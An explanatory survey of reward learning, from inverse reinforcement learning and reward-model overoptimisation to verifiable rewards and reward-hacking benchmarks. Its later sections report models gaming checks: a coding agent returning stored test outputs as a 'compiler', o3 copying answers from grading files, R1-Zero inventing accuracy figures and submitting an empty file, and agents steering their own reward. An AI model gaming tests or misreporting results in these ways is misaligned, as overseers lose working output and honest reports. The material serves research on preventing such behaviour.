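Some tasks are easier to demonstrate than to judge in short clips. A learner can copy a driver's demonstrations, but a copied sequence of turns is useless once the road layout changes. If the designer knew what the driver was trying to achieve, she could train a new policy for the new road. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best available.

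Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains their condition for a reward to fit. Give each state's best action, according to the expert, the label 1. Let R be the list of rewards for all states, and let P₁ be the table of probabilities that action 1 leads from each state to each other state. Then V, the return the expert can expect from each state, is

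V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal if, for every other action a and in every state,

(P₁ − Pₐ)V ≥ 0

The expert's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. If the reward R is zero in every state, the value V is zero in every state too, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fits anything the expert might do.

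Many useful rewards also fit the same behaviour. Suppose a person five steps from a goal always walks straight to it. She might get 10 for arriving, or 20, or she might lose 1 for every step. Adding a potential based on distance to any of these rewards would not change the best policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates constant rewards and changes of scale from a more serious case, in which two really different rewards make the same behaviour optimal in the situations observed.

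Ng and Russell favour the candidate reward that makes the expert's action better than the next best action by the widest margin, within a limit on the size of the rewards. They also penalise the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. In one of their examples, only one state has a non-zero reward. Their method therefore tends to select simple rewards, but the expert may have wanted something more complicated.

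For tasks with too many states to list, Ng and Russell express the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's average speed. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, trains a policy with them and compares the policy with the expert. It then changes the weights so that the expert scores higher than the policies trained so far, and repeats. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) recommend learning from demonstrations for tasks like driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade off different aims. But the designer still has to choose the features. If she leaves out passenger comfort, the learned reward can't include it, however carefully the expert drives.

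Later methods often assume that people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one. This makes some rewards easier to rule out. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that in one common model of this kind, a person with a constant reward would act at random, so purposeful behaviour is evidence against a constant reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that in such a model, behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. The observer needs to know how often the person takes each action, but can only estimate this from real demonstrations.

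Ambiguity is often harmless if the learner will work in the same environment as the demonstrator, because any reward with the same best policy will do. It is much more serious when the environment changes. Suppose a woman regularly takes a ferry whose crossings are equally likely to be calm or rough, and staying at home is worth 0 to her. Every crossing might be worth 1 to her, or a calm one might be worth 10 and a rough one −8. Both rewards average 1, so either would explain why she goes. On a route where 90 per cent of crossings are rough, the first still averages 1 but the second averages −6.2, so she should take the trip under the first reward and stay at home under the second.

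*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Whenever an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, behaviour in the old one may leave the inferred reward almost completely unconstrained. Comparisons can help, because a person who compares a clip of a calm crossing with a clip of a rough one shows directly which she prefers.

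### A robot dog and a real one

Recordings of movement can also replace part of a hand-written reward. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) rewarded a four-legged robot for moving and turning at the speeds its operator requested, but this reward didn't specify how the robot should move. A simulated robot trained on it alone followed the commands accurately by vibrating its legs violently against the ground. These movements exploited errors in the simulator's physics and could have damaged a real robot.

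Escontrela and colleagues compared their method with a version of Rudin and colleagues' walking reward that had 13 terms about how the robot should move. They replaced all 13 with a score learned from 4.5 seconds of movement recorded from a German Shepherd.

To learn the score, a network called a discriminator receives pairs of consecutive body states, some from the recordings and some from the simulated robot. It trains to output D = 1 for the dog and D = −1 for the robot. The robot's reward for style is

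max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

If the discriminator classifies the robot's movement as the dog's and outputs 1, the robot gets a style reward of 1. An output of 0 gives 0.75, and an output of −1 gives 0. As the robot's movements become more like the dog's, the discriminator trains on them and learns to detect smaller differences. The full reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times the reward for following commands. The robot doesn't have to copy a particular recording from start to finish, so its speeds and turns can differ from the dog's.

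The simulated robots had to walk at four speeds from 0.4 to 1.6 metres per second. Their energy use is the motors' power divided by the product of their weight and speed, and lower is better.

| Reward | Average error in speed (m/s) | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Following commands only | 0.02 | 5.2 to 14.0 |
| Commands and 13 written terms | 0.06 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Commands and learned style score | 0.06 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

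The robot trained with the simplest reward matched the requested speeds most accurately but was the least usable. The robot trained with the learned score was as accurate as the one trained with the written terms and used less energy. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the saving to the dog movements the score was learned from, since evolution has made dogs efficient walkers. Their real robot also changed from a pace to a canter when told to go faster, although the reward had no term for gait.

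The result depends on having a suitable animal to record. Escontrela and colleagues still had to adapt the dog's movements to the robot's body and choose how much weight to give style. A robot with six wheels and an arm would need another source of good examples. The discriminator measures only whether a movement resembles the recordings, not whether it is good, so recordings of a limping dog would presumably have trained the robot to limp.

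Later work on walking robots still combines a written task reward with a learned style score. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) applies this combination to humanoid robots and notes that it lets engineers quickly see where the robot goes wrong by comparing it with the recorded movement. *DAMP* (2026) adjusts the balance between the task reward and the style score during training.

Some of the hand-written terms have returned, however. According to *ADP* (2026), Wu and colleagues combined a style score with a task reward and other terms that restrain the robot's movements. Most style scores depend on how the body moves, but the discriminator in *ADP* compares features of the physical dynamics, so that a humanoid stays close to physically sensible behaviour even after a push.

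### What it costs to learn a reward

Labels can be inexpensive. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons, at a few seconds each, took about five hours, or $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. A label costs much more if the person has to check a long calculation or needs years of training to tell a good answer from a bad one. A designer who changes her mind about the task may also need new labels, whereas she can often adjust a written reward by changing a number.

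Labellers' errors make the reward less accurate. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as artificial ones or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40 per cent fewer artificial labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest several causes, including the contractors' mistakes and disagreements. More labels can average out random mistakes, but they don't remove a bias the labellers share. If everyone mistakes fast movement for skilful movement, the reward model will learn to reward speed. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for these methods, notes that the usual formula doesn't account for how a particular person is irrational or biased, which can lead to wrong conclusions about what that person wants. Labellers can also misjudge what they see, as when a robot hand in one of OpenAI's tests only appeared to grasp an object.

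People can't judge what a video clip doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large motor forces from their robot tasks because a person watching a clip can't see those forces. Large forces matter on a real robot because they wear out the motors. A designer could add the penalty back as a written term, but she would again have to choose a weight.

Comparisons also give a poor measure of how bad a rare disaster is. Suppose people always prefer a clip of a parked car to a clip of a crash. If the reward model puts the crash 5 points below parking, it predicts that people will choose the parked car 94 per cent of the time, after allowing for random answers. If it puts the crash 500 points below, it predicts 95 per cent. Almost any set of labels will fit both rewards, but they imply very different levels of acceptable risk for a car. A short video shows one outcome without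 its probability. The results of Skalse and colleagues imply that choices between gambles would distinguish the two rewards, for example a choice between staying parked and taking a trip with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing.

A designer can check a written reward by arithmetic. Knox and colleagues could add up the CARLA terms for a crash and see that the penalty was far too small. Even the small networks that Christiano and colleagues used as reward models for robot tasks could not be checked this way, because each had thousands of weights and no single weight set the penalty for a fall. The designer can still run recordings of good and bad behaviour through such a network and compare the total rewards. This tests only the behaviour she thought to record, and the learner may find other behaviour.

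## How learned rewards fail

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues say that repeatedly patching written rewards led researchers to learn rewards from people instead. But an agent can also exploit mistakes in a learned reward model.

A reward model learns from comparisons of behaviour that earlier policies produced, so its scores are most reliable for similar behaviour. Training then favours high-scoring behaviour, which may score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out a simple case in which an answer's true quality and the model's error are independent. If both follow bell curves of the same width, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the average is error, on average, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is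 only about 2 points better than average.

Harder optimisation still helps in this case, though less than the scores indicate. Quality falls only if something else goes wrong. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons because none was very long, the reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra words stop helping. Training past the point where the true objective stops improving is called overoptimisation.

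### Atari agents with a frozen reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) showed how much learned rewards depend on continued labelling. The agents learned nine Atari games from recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's real score. The researchers added labels for new clips and updated the reward model after every 100,000 steps.

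The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly.

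Continued labelling closes such loopholes. Once an agent starts to exploit one, the behaviour appears in the new clips, the annotator prefers other clips, and the updated model gives the behaviour less reward. While labelling continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily in some runs, especially when labels contained mistakes, but they found no lasting exploit.

A program generated most of these labels from the real score, so an exploit couldn't make them wrong. Human annotators introduced new faults. In Pong and Breakout they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Like designers who write a reward by hand, these annotators used hints to shape it, and their hints failed in similar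 ways.

### Where the true score peaks

Measuring exactly when overoptimisation begins would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They used it to label pairs of answers from a language model, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimise against a small model and check the results with the gold model.

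They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They used the KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved from the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to give an answer than the starting model was.

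With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how much optimisation helps at first and β sets how quickly the benefit wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.66 by n = 60,000. If β is 0.2 instead, the peak is 1.25, at an n of about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

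Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their true scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

The policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than the one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their peaks at almost the same distance from the start. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, but this result differs from the experiments of Pan and colleagues, where larger networks often exploited hand-written rewards more.

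The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts a benefit from the repeated labelling that protected the Atari agents. If the designer divides training into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final true score is βd log k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, and left testing it to future work.

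These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, and their exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the general pattern has lasted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it across model sizes and training methods, including methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It also reports that overoptimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

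In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their new formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results and held for different model sizes and levels of label noise.

A designer can't find the peak just by testing the reward model on a fixed set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their verdicts, notes that earlier evaluations already distinguished accuracy on such tests from the performance of the trained policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system against human judgements kept out of training. A gold model can't replace that check, because people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they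 want, while a gold model has no intentions that its labels could misrepresent.

### Why a proxy can help first and harm later

The true score can rise and then fall even if the proxy doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so each policy is a point in a space with flat boundaries. A reward function is a direction in that space, and training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

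Suppose a robot can work up to 10 hours and starts by cleaning the kitchen for 2 hours and the bedroom for 2. Each hour of cleaning is worth 1 to the owner in the kitchen and 2 in the bedroom, but the proxy gives 3 in the kitchen and 1 in the bedroom. If we draw these rewards as arrows on a graph of kitchen hours against bedroom hours, they are 45 degrees apart.

| Stage of training | Kitchen hours | Bedroom hours | Proxy return | True return |
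|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| All 10 hours in use | 6.5 | 3.5 | 23 | 13.5 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

At first the robot has spare time, so training adds hours in both rooms and both returns rise. Once the robot works all 10 hours, the policy is at a boundary, and the robot can raise the proxy return only by moving hours from the bedroom to the kitchen. Each hour it moves adds 2 to the proxy return and subtracts 1 from the true return.

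If the proxy gave 3 for the kitchen and 4 for the bedroom, the robot would move hours the other way at the boundary, and the true return would keep rising to 20. A proxy that points in nearly the same direction as the true objective is therefore less likely to make the true return fall. Larger tasks have many boundaries, and the policy may turn the wrong way at any of them.

Karwowski and colleagues found a fall in 19.3 per cent of their experiments, which used small artificial worlds and randomly generated rewards. This shows that the effect is neither rare nor inevitable, but the figure isn't an estimate for real rewards.

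They also give a rule for stopping in time, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true objective. The designer stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below the sine of that limit times the proxy's steepest possible gain. In the table, the steepest gain is 3.16, so a limit of 45 degrees gives a threshold of 2.24. The gain along the boundary is only 1.41, so she would stop when the robot's 10 hours were full.

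The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any true objective within the angle could start to decline, even if most would still improve. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may give no protection.

### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Designers usually limit optimisation with a drift penalty, which they subtract from the learned reward R:

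R − λ log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives a particular answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and λ is a weight the designer chooses. An answer that has become 10,000 times more likely loses about 0.37 of reward with λ = 0.04, and about 1.1 with λ = 0.12. Averaged over the answers of the model in training, the penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the starting model.

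The penalty keeps the policy near behaviour that the reward model can score reliably, but it doesn't correct the model's mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. A larger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty also applies to improvements as well as exploits, so an excellent answer receives the same penalty as a bad one if the starting model was equally unlikely to give either.

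In a similar set-up, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that, with a single reward model, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation but left the final policy significantly worse than it could have been.

### Long answers and the attempts to shorten them

Language models trained on people's preferences often give longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this with models of 7 billion parameters and three sets of comparisons. The WebGPT labels came from people, the Stack labels came from votes on technical questions, and the RLCD set came from a language model.

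Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. On the WebGPT dataset, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2 per cent of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack.

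Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD it won 64 per cent, against 63. The judges were language models imitating people and may have favoured long answers. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD, so length alone doesn't explain the wins. The policies trained on length also had a drift penalty, and without it their win rates fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevented the policies from reaching the target length by repeating text.

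The data had a small bias towards longer answers, which were preferred in 56 per cent of the WebGPT pairs, 60 per cent of the Stack pairs and 63 per cent of the RLCD pairs. Yet the reward models' scores had correlations with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The models had trouble learning from most of the comparisons, and in most of the ones they learned easily, the longer answer was preferred.

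Singhal and colleagues tried many ways to remove the bias. One was a length penalty, which gave shorter answers a bonus. Another balanced the data by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The table gives the average answer length in tokens for each method and how often the judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary training. A dash means there was no usable result.

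| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary, λ = 0.04 | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Drift penalty raised to λ = 0.12 | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Balanced data | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |

On WebGPT, the stronger drift penalty removed most of the extra length, but the judges liked the answers less. On RLCD, it didn't shorten the answers. With the length penalty, training did not raise the reward on two of the three datasets. On the third, it produced shorter answers that the judges again liked less.

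Balancing the data worked very well on Stack, where the answers became shorter than the starting model's and the judges preferred them. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model then picked the preferred answer only 52.6 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. No method worked on all three datasets. A bias towards length is also hard to patch because longer answers are sometimes better, so a penalty can remove useful information along with the padding.

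### Several reward models instead of one

Designers can also train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes this as a practical way to reduce overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random starting points, then combined the models' scores in three ways.

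Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 2, while four give answer B a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 9. The average is 2 for A and 2.6 for B, so a policy trained on the average would learn to give B because of one faulty model. Taking the lowest score gives A 2 and B 1. The remaining method subtracts a multiple of the variance, which measures how much the models disagree, from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, A stays at 2 and B falls to about −2.5.

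Coste and colleagues tested this with a gold model and reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Under best-of-n, using the lowest score or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation for n up to 12,500, and the final gold score was up to about 75 per cent higher than with a single reward model. Using the plain average still led to overoptimisation when the labels contained errors.

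Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a drift penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large.

An ensemble of reward models protects against errors that its members don't share. Using the lowest score works if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, but five models trained on the same comparisons may all learn to favour longer answers. Coste and colleagues reversed 25 per cent of the labels at random, so their experiment gives little evidence about a consistent bias in the data.

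### When a learner can influence its reward

Collecting human feedback while the agent trains, as in the Atari experiments, creates a different risk. If the agent's actions affect that feedback, the agent may be able to steer people towards a reward that is easier to earn. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose the easier goal by asking the mother.

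A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward it should expect to end up with. In one test on a small grid, money lay one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The mother's answer, "banker" or "doctor", counted as correct, and each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. Even when the agent knew that she would say "banker", it walked over to ask her before fetching the money, because its reward function didn't count as settled until it had asked. It earned 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight to the money.

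When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them and took the money. It calculated a return of 4.9 because, without asking, it gave each career half the weight. Its true return was −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

An agent can game a learned reward even when its actions leave the expected reward function unchanged. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the learning process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to be rewarded for the other side's win, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

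The stronger condition requires the reward to depend only on facts that the agent can't change. Asking questions can then reveal the reward but not alter it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process that meets this condition uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write down in an hour could do the writing itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it had to maximise the reward that the person would have written had the agent never been switched on.

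An uninfluenceable learning process is difficult to combine with continued correction. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer of an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. However, the agents they analyze use a model of how their reward is learned to plan their actions. The Atari agents were trained on a reward model that stayed fixed within each round, so training presumably gave them little incentive to influence later labels.

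### Patches in the data

A learned reward still needs patching. The designer has to set the weights of the drift penalty, any length penalty and the penalty for disagreement between reward models. She does the rest of the patching by adding, removing or rebalancing comparisons in the data.

Patching through data can fix an exploit without anyone having to work out why it scored well or write a term to forbid it. In the Atari experiments, labels on the new clips were enough. But this works only while the labelling continues, and only if the annotators can recognise the fault. A general preference for long answers, for example, is hard to notice when someone is judging one pair at a time.

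## Simple checks and added reward terms in training language models

For some tasks a designer doesn't need a reward model, because a program can check the result. The program might compare the answer to a maths problem with a known one, or run code against a set of tests. Researchers call a reward from a fixed check like this a verifiable reward. It fits Sutton and Barto's advice because the model receives it for the final result, however it got there.

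### Two rules and no reward model

The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained language models to reason. The company trained R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only reinforcement learning and skipping the usual step of showing the model worked examples.

R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. The model earned the accuracy reward if its final answer was right. For maths, it had to put the answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming, the system ran the model's code on prepared tests. The model earned the format reward for writing its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. Neither part depended on how it reasoned. DeepSeek suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Sutton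 and Barto make much the same argument about chess.

DeepSeek says it didn't use a neural reward model on these tasks because it had seen language models hack such reward models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the whole process. That rules out the solution that worked for the Atari agents, which was to keep correcting the reward model with new labels.

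A reward for right answers is sparse, so it helps only if the model sometimes gets one. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, like the robot that never finds the exit of the maze. A group of 16 contains at least one right answer 93 per cent of the time if the model gets the question right in 15 per cent of attempts, but only 1.6 per cent of the time if it gets the question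 right once in a thousand attempts.

The same formula makes the format reward fairly harmless. Once all 16 answers have the right format, each gets the same format reward, and subtracting the mean removes it.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question, accuracy reached 86.7 per cent, well above that of the average human competitor. The model's answers also grew much longer. It began to check its own work and try other approaches, although the reward included no term for either behaviour.

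### A term for readable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. This didn't lower the model's reward, because the check covered only the format and the final answer. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward when training R1, the version meant for wider use. This reward was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

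DeepSeek tested this patch on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The new term kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The term made little difference to scores on a maths benchmark but slightly lowered scores on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores because people prefer reasoning they can read. That seems reasonable, though a test on one small model gives only a rough idea of how much the term lowered the performance of the full-sized R1.

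A small reward term can affect training more than its size suggests, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are right, but eight use the target language for 95 per cent of their words and eight for 99 per cent. The rewards differ by only 0.04, but the standard deviation is 0.02, so A is −1 for the first eight answers and +1 for the others. A would have the same values if half the answers were right and half were wrong. A minor term can therefore affect training on questions the model has mastered as strongly as correctness does on harder ones.

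R1 also needed learned rewards, because no program can check whether a piece of advice is helpful. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, keeping the preferred and rejected answers similar in length to avoid a bias towards long ones. It trained another for safety on 106,000 labelled examples. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because it had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming, a case of overoptimisation. So the usual example of training with simple rewards is really R1-Zero, since R1 finished its training on a mixture of fixed checks, learned rewards and a language term.

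### Code that passes the tests

A fixed check can be wrong too. Tests run a program on a limited set of inputs, so code can pass every test and still fail on other inputs.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests. It then scored the finished programs on hidden tests that combined the same features. One task was to write a compiler for the programming language C. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table. Its own 2,900-line "compiler" just looked up each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

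The agent had already written a genuine compiler earlier in the same run. It passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept whichever program scored highest on the visible tests. Selecting among the agent's attempts was enough to cause the failure without any training of its neural network, as with best-of-n sampling against a faulty reward model.

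Such blatant cheating was rare. More often, an agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database program handled every command in the visible tests correctly but passed only 35 per cent of the hidden tests, which combined the commands. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the two scores as reward hacking, but an honest programmer with too little skill would produce a similar gap. Lack of skill may explain why weaker models had larger gaps in their experiments. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, often found that larger networks exploited faulty rewards more.

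Adding tests, the obvious patch, had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. The researchers think richer tests help an agent that has the skill but lacks the feedback, and can widen the gap when the combinations are difficult to program.

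A more basic limit of tests is that they can prove a program wrong but not right. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models that must say whether a given program is correct. If a model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. If it answers "correct", the reward can only depend on whether the available tests find a fault.

Suppose the tests miss the bug in 40 per cent of faulty programs, and the model can find a failing input 30 per cent of the time. When the evidence strongly suggests that a program is faulty, the model receives an average reward of 0.4 for answering "correct" and 0.3 for answering "buggy". Answering "correct" is then the better policy, at least until the model gets better at finding failing inputs. The outcome can depend on whether the model first learns to call faulty programs correct or to find failing inputs. *Honesty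 Is a Race* compares a real check of the failing input with a lottery that gives a reward just as often at the start of training, and finds that the two can lead to opposite results. Practice can raise the model's reward under the real check but not under the lottery.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines the effects of continued training with an imperfect check. In one language model, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. The reward alone doesn't show this decline, because a wrong answer that passes the check gets the same reward as a right one. In tasks that call for a general rule, models trained with such checks often list each example's label instead.

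### How often models take a shortcut

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure how readily fully trained models exploit a check. They give a model a task with an honest solution and a shortcut, then record what the model does.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on multi-step work with data and code. In one task, a model had to search a large log file for certain records. OpenAI's o3 found the answers in a file that the grading program used and copied them. In another task, R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program's code and saw that the program never opened the model file. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file.

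The table gives the share of runs with an exploit for five of the models. The hard versions took more work to solve honestly but had the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

R1-Zero had the highest rate of the 13 models. It shares its architecture and initial training data with DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, so the difference in their rates must come from later training. This fits the idea that rewarding a model only for passing checks teaches it to look for ways around them. But R1-Zero also wasn't trained on the examples of good behaviour that V3 learned from, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. Results from heavy reinforcement learning in one pair of models may also not hold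 for others. Thaman also found that models trained more for reasoning had higher rates within each of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ranges, but those models differ in many other ways.

Thaman reduced exploits by hiding the grading files, protecting the checking code and verifying each step separately. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent.

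Among models that show their reasoning, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient. Researchers have reported that penalising a model's written reasoning can conceal a fault without removing it, and Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues on this point.

Rates of reward hacking vary widely between benchmarks. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven newer models to build the best predictor they could for a table of made-up data. In one task, each row belonged to an entity such as a user, and an agent could do well on the public test by looking up that user's other rows. This did not help on the hidden test, where all the users were new. Two language models judged that 57.1 per cent of runs overall involved reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5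 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

The two benchmarks count different things, so their results don't mean that Claude models became much worse after version 4.5. The agents in BAITBENCH were told to raise the public score, and using a known customer's history is often a sensible way to predict what that customer will do. Such shortcuts are harder to excuse when the instructions explicitly warned against them, but the rate was still 54.0 per cent with the warning, only 6.2 points lower than without it.

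*EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking was far more common on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones, and that the rate had fallen over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. But models hacked less on problems they could solve, so the newer models may only have shifted to hacking on harder problems.

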